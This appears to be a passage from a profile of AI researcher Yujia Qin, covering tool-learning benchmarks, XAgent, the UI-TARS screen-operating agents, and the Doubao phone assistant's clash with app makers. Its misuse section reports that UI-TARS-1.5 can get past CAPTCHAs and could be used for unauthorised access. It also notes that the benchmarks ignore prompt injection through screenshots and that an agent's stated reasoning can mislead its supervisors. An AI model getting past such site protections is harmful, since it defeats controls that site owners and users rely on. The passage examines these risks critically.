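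StableToolBench gives up some realism for this stability. Guo and colleagues say that a simulated weather service need only return a reasonable temperature, not the true one. People shown real and simulated responses could not reliably tell them apart. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model operates its tools sensibly, but not whether the user ends up with correct information. It also leaves out the failures that an agent would meet in real use. The simulator is itself a commercial model that OpenAI can change or withdraw, a weakness that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

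Replacing the server did not fix the training data. *ToolGrad* (2025) reports that some ToolBench test requests are impossible with the tools provided, and that the training solutions contain wrong tool calls. The search tree does not prevent wrong calls, because if a model makes one but recovers without giving up, the call stays in the successful path. A model trained on that path learns to copy it. Some researchers now keep the requests and discard the solutions. *ParaTool* (2026) takes requests from ToolBench, removes any that overlap with the StableToolBench test, and has open models generate new solutions.

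### XAgent

In 2023 OpenBMB also released XAgent, a program that uses a language model, preferably GPT-4, to carry out long tasks by itself. According to OpenBMB's *XAgent* page on GitHub, the goal was "a super-intelligent agent that can solve any given task". An outer loop divides the task into subtasks and revises the plan as results come in. An inner loop carries out each subtask and, according to E2B, a company that lists AI agents, uses ReACT to do so. When asked to analyse a data file, for example, XAgent planned to inspect the file, check which software was available, write and run the analysis, and draft a report.

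XAgent's tools include a web browser, a file editor, a Python notebook, a command line and the RapidAPI collection from ToolBench. They run inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's computer, which limits the damage a bad command can do to the machine but doesn't protect against a bad call to an outside service. XAgent can also stop and ask the user for help, as it did when a user asked for restaurant suggestions without naming a city or a budget.

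OpenBMB tested XAgent on more than 50 tasks, including research, programming and mathematics, and reports that people clearly preferred its results to AutoGPT's. This is weak evidence of how capable XAgent was, because OpenBMB was testing its own product against one early rival. OpenBMB credits the software only to the "XAgent Team", and Qin has no documented role in it beyond the link through ToolBench. He is, however, the seventh of 15 authors of a later, related paper on agents that find and add tools themselves, *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* (Lyu, Cong and colleagues, 2025).

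XAgent's public code has been inactive since 12 August 2024 and had 61 unresolved issues in June 2026, according to What's Trending in AI's *OpenBMB XAgent* (2026). Some work may have continued elsewhere. On the project page *XAgent*, Haotian Chen (2023), who was a postdoctoral researcher at THUNLP, describes leading a reworking of the software for reinforcement learning.

### Training and testing in 2026

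All these scores are now outdated. Textbook accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still mention ToolBench's 16,464 APIs when they introduce it, but developers have newer and larger collections. *TOUCAN* (2025) contains 1.5 million synthetic examples made with real tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on the results of the models' own tool calls, as in ReTool, a ByteDance paper that Qin co-authored.

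Synthetic data can still leave out what happens when a tool fails. *ToolLoop* (2026) uses a language model to check its examples, and the model's judgments matched people's on 94 of 100 sampled examples. But the tools never run, so it is unclear whether the data prepares a model for timeouts or garbled responses.

Newer tests reintroduce such failures under controlled conditions. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) adds five kinds of fault to working tools but ensures that a careful agent can still reach the right answer. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) surrounds 185 working tools with 925 faulty ones, including some that are deprecated and some that return outdated values. The faulty tools' descriptions disclose the problem, so an agent that reads carefully can avoid them. For longer projects, *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user to give the agent feedback as it works, then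 runs the finished product in a container and grades it against a list of criteria.

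## Agents that operate computers and phones: ByteDance since 2024

Qin's main papers at ByteDance are about GUI agents, which operate software through its graphical user interface. Most software is built for people to use this way, by looking at a screen and clicking. ToolLLaMA could only call services whose owners had published an API, but a GUI agent can operate a program that has no API and whose owner may not want agents to use it.

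### From researcher to head of department

Qin joined Seed in July 2024 through Top Seed, a recruitment programme that offers some new PhDs at least a million yuan a year, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The article also connects Qin with earlier research at ModelBest, although Qin's homepage lists no post there. By February 2025 Qin was supervising at least one intern at Seed.

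In August 2026 ByteDance reorganised Seed's foundation-model team and put Qin in charge of one of four new departments, Product Posttrain-Work. Post-training is all the work done on a model after its first long training on general data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reports that the department works on business applications and on agent abilities for products such as the Doubao and Dola assistants. A news item carried by the brokerage Webull adds that the department also integrates and releases the agent models, and that all four heads report to Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed. The evidence for the appointment is a set of press accounts that agree with one another, though one of them, TMTPost's *字节Seed大重组*, draws partly on leaked internal emails. Leiphone still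 described Qin as holding the post on 1 December 2026.

In October 2026, Seed announced a separate department for alignment and preparedness, which will invest more in the safety of agent models, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

### UI-TARS: one model that reads the screen

Six months after Qin joined ByteDance, *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presented a model that operates computers and phones from screenshots alone. Five of the paper's 35 authors share first authorship. Qin is listed first and is also one of two corresponding authors. Two of the other first authors, Yining Ye and Shihao Liang, had worked with Qin at Tsinghua.

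Most GUI agents at the time were frameworks. A general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o planned the steps, following prompts that engineers wrote by hand, and a separate program found the buttons. Many also read the text behind the screen, such as a web page's HTML code. That text is long and differs between platforms, and reading it often requires special system permissions. UI-TARS is a native agent model, a single model trained end to end to perceive, reason and act. Engineers no longer have to design a workflow, but training the model requires recordings of whole tasks, and few existed in 2024.

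At step n the model writes a thought, t_n, and then chooses an action, a_n, with probability

P(t_n, a_n | q, t_1, a_1, …, t_{n−1}, a_{n−1}, o_{n−5}, …, o_n)

Here q is the user's request and o_n is the current screenshot. The model's input includes all its earlier thoughts and actions but only the five previous screenshots, because images take up a lot of space. If a user asks for a flight, the first screenshot might show an airline's search page. The model writes that it should fill in the destination first and outputs a click at the position of that field. The device carries out the click and returns a new screenshot.

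The model uses the same basic actions on every device: click, drag, scroll, type and wait. A click on Windows and a tap on a phone count as one action, so what the model learns on one platform can carry over to another. Desktop computers add keyboard shortcuts, double clicks and right clicks, and phones add long presses and buttons such as "back" and "home". The model ends its work with "Finished" when the task is complete, or with "CallUser" when it needs the person to step in, for example to log in.

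Hitting the right spot is hard because an icon may measure 10 by 10 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, about 1/20,000 of the screen's area. Training data for this was easy to get, since software can extract the position of every element on a page. Public datasets alone supplied about 18 million elements. Recordings of complete tasks were much scarcer. Public datasets had about 145,000 for phones, 6,400 for the web and none for desktop computers, so the team had people record their own work on PCs. These recordings averaged 15 steps; the paper does not give their number.

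The recordings contained actions without reasons. The team first showed another model the correct action at each step and had it write a thought to go with it. Qin and colleagues recognised that such a thought can match the action only superficially. They therefore also had an early version of UI-TARS write several thoughts and actions without knowing the answer, and kept a thought that led to the correct action. This is a better test, but a model can still choose the right action after bad reasoning, so the thoughts can mislead someone who reads them to supervise the agent.

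On three benchmarks similar to the training data, a version of UI-TARS that generated thoughts before acting did slightly worse than one that acted immediately, because the thoughts sometimes described objects that were not on the screen. The version with thoughts did better when the model could produce 16 or 64 candidate answers, and clearly better on AndroidWorld, a test for which UI-TARS had no training data.

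### Learning from its own mistakes

To get more recordings, the team ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual PCs. In each round, the current model attempted a set of tasks. The team used simple rules to remove attempts with obvious faults, such as clicks that changed nothing, and other models scored the rest. People then checked some of the attempts that passed and cut each one off at its first error. The team fine-tuned the model on what remained and had annotators revise the tasks for the next round.

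Clean recordings don't show a model how to recover from mistakes, because the people who make them avoid errors. Annotators therefore marked mistakes in the model's own attempts and supplied two kinds of correction: the action the model should have taken, and the best next step after the mistake. If the model had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, for instance, the next step was to reopen the page.

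A last stage used both the mistakes and the corrections, through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It minimises

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(a′|s) / π_old(a′|s)) − β log(π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)))]

where s is the request and history, a is the mistaken action and a′ is the corrected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an action, and π_old is the probability before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the changes count. The error falls as the model makes the correction more likely and the mistake less likely than before.

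The abstract describes this learning as needing "minimal human intervention". That is generous, since people revised the tasks, inspected attempts and wrote the corrections.

The team started with Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba that handles images and text. They tested the resulting model on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop and web programs, and on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

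| System | OSWorld, 15 steps | OSWorld, 50 steps | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B with DPO | 22.7 | 24.6 | – |
| UI-TARS-72B without DPO | 18.8 | – | 46.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B with DPO | 18.7 | – | – |
| UI-TARS-7B without DPO | 17.7 | – | 33.0 |
| Claude | 14.9 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 5.0 | – | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o with Aria-UI | 15.2 | – | 44.8 |

UI-TARS beat Anthropic's Claude by a wide margin when both were limited to 15 steps, and by much less when both had 50. On AndroidWorld, the paper highlights a comparison with GPT-4o alone, which scored 34.5. GPT-4o did better when paired with Aria-UI, a separate model for locating screen elements, and UI-TARS led that pair by about two tasks out of 116. The results showed that a native model could match hand-built systems on phones and surpass them on desktops, though UI-TARS still failed three in four desktop tasks. DPO raised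 the large model's score by almost four points but the small model's by only one.

### Reinforcement learning and a terminal

The first UI-TARS learned one step at a time from recordings and corrections. Its successors also used reinforcement learning on whole attempts at a task. UI-TARS-1.5 came out in April 2025, and ByteDance credits it to the Seed team as a whole. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* came out that September, and Qin is one of its many authors.

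UI-TARS-2 reuses more of its own output in training. In each round, the latest model makes new attempts at tasks. The best attempts go into fine-tuning, and weaker ones go into an earlier, less selective stage of training. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on tasks of many steps. When a program can check the result, that program sets the reward. For open-ended tasks, UI-TARS-2 itself judges whether the attempt succeeded, which saves labour but means that it can miss mistakes caused by its own blind spots.

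The agent can now use files and a terminal for typing commands, as well as the screen, in an isolated test environment called a sandbox. This suits work such as programming, which is slow with a mouse. The team also trained specialist models for different kinds of task and merged them by interpolating between their parameters. Merging works only if models with parameters between those of the specialists also perform well, a property Qin had studied in 2022 in the work on mode connectivity.

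The next table compares the series with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs, and Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Test | UI-TARS | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.6 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 72.7 |
| AndroidWorld | 46.6 | 64.2 | 73.3 | – |
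| BrowseComp | – | – | 29.6 | 84.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | – | – | 68.7 | 80.8 |
| Terminal Bench | – | – | 45.3 | – |

The OSWorld figures are only roughly comparable because UI-TARS-1.5 had up to 100 steps and Anthropic used a corrected version of the test. Still, the score almost doubled within eight months of the first paper, and by early 2026 a general-purpose model had matched the score of about 72% that people achieved on the original tasks. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 as well.

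Qin has also worked on agents outside office software. ReTool (2025), on which Qin is fifth of nine authors, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to run code while solving a mathematics problem. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 67% on AIME, an American school competition, after 400 training steps, compared with 40% after 1,080 steps for a version trained without code.

The csauthors.net bibliography *Yujia Qin* also lists two papers from late 2025 on game-playing agents. Game-TARS plays many games with ordinary keyboard and mouse input, and succeeded about twice as often as the best earlier model on open-ended Minecraft tasks. Lumine learned to play Genshin Impact in real time from the screen, and completed a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as a person.

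### Misuse

The first UI-TARS paper has no section on misuse, although an agent that can operate any screen has, in effect, every tool that its user has. Its conclusion discusses future agents that direct their own learning through continuous interaction with the real world. The 2023 survey on tool learning, by contrast, had discussed which tools a model should have at all.

"CallUser" is the closest thing to a safeguard in the design, because it hands control back to a person. The OSWorld evaluation did little to encourage its use, since the team treated a call to the user as a judgment that the task was impossible, and an agent that asked for help with a feasible task got no credit. As used in the paper, neither OSWorld nor AndroidWorld measures resistance to prompt injections, which can reach the model through any page in a screenshot.

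ByteDance released the models for download. The page for *UI-TARS-7B-DPO* lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A company cannot recall a downloaded model from someone who abuses it, whereas it could close that person's account on an online service.

The project page for UI-TARS-1.5 is more open about the danger, warning that the model can get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and that people could use it for unauthorised access or to automate protected content. ByteDance said extensive internal safety evaluations were under way, but it had already released the seven-billion-parameter version. The page also warns that the model may misidentify things on the screen and act on the error, especially in unfamiliar programs.

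### The Doubao phone

In December 2025, ByteDance and ZTE released a preview of the Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone priced at 3,499 yuan. The assistant reportedly ran a closed version of UI-TARS. If a user asked for a cup of milk tea, it could open a delivery app, find a shop and fill in the order, then leave the user to confirm the payment. Press accounts of the phone attribute the product decisions to ByteDance, not to Qin.

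The assistant ran into trouble with other companies' apps the next day. Fu Xiaoyin (2026) gives the sequence in a blog post, *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*. On 2 December, WeChat began logging out some people who had used the assistant in it, warning of an abnormal login environment. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat on 3 December. WeChat said that it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have been triggered. Users then had trouble logging in to Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, and some banking apps displayed risk warnings. On 5 December, ByteDance restricted the assistant in financial apps, games and apps that pay users rewards for activity.

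WeChat's explanation is plausible, because fraud controls screen for software that imitates a person, as the assistant does. But the app companies also had commercial reasons to object. If the assistant compares products and picks one, Taobao may still make the sale, but the customer no longer sees its recommendations and advertisements. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Alibaba, which owns Taobao and is affiliated with the payment app Alipay, are also developing rival assistants.

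The privacy dispute was about the assistant's access to the whole screen. It had a system-level permission to tap and swipe inside other companies' apps, and its screenshots could include bank balances or private messages. ByteDance replied that the assistant used this permission only with the user's authorisation, and that its servers neither stored the screen content nor used it for training. That answers part of the objection, but a screenshot of a chat also contains messages from the other person, who has not given authorisation.

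Chinese regulators' May 2026 guidelines give users the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to make the final decision, and they prohibit agents from exceeding their authorisation, as Zheng Jiayi explains in *字节Seed单设安全部门*. The dispute over the phone was about the app owner's permission rather than the user's.

ByteDance tried to settle that question with a protocol that lets developers declare whether an agent may operate their app. It launched the protocol on 14 September 2026, together with a consumer version of the assistant. Caijing's *豆包手机助手发布消费者版本* (2026) also reports that ByteDance promised to collect only necessary data and to limit the agent's actions by level of risk. For the first 30 days, the assistant would not operate any outside app that had not accepted it. After that, ByteDance would gradually give it access to apps, according to their risk, unless the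 developer had refused, so a developer who did nothing would be treated as having agreed.

Reporters from National Business Daily tested the new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, when it went on sale two days later. The assistant could not carry out tasks in WeChat, Taobao, the delivery app Meituan or the social network Xiaohongshu, though it could use ByteDance's own products, according to the newspaper's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026).

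The 30 days ended on 14 October with 151 apps on the refusal list. Lü Qian (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, counts 65 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay. The list also includes the apps of several banks and the AI assistants DeepSeek and Kimi. Lü infers that messaging services have to protect private conversations, shops and payment services have to settle who is liable for mistaken orders, and games have to keep out cheats. Lü thinks the makers of DeepSeek and Kimi more likely want to keep their own users. Fu notes that Tencent and Alibaba gave no reasons.

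Tencent has taken a different approach to agents. In June 2026 WeChat began letting developers of mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, either authorise an AI to use their services or build special interfaces for it. An agent that works this way can call only the functions the developer offers, much as ToolLLaMA called APIs in 2023.
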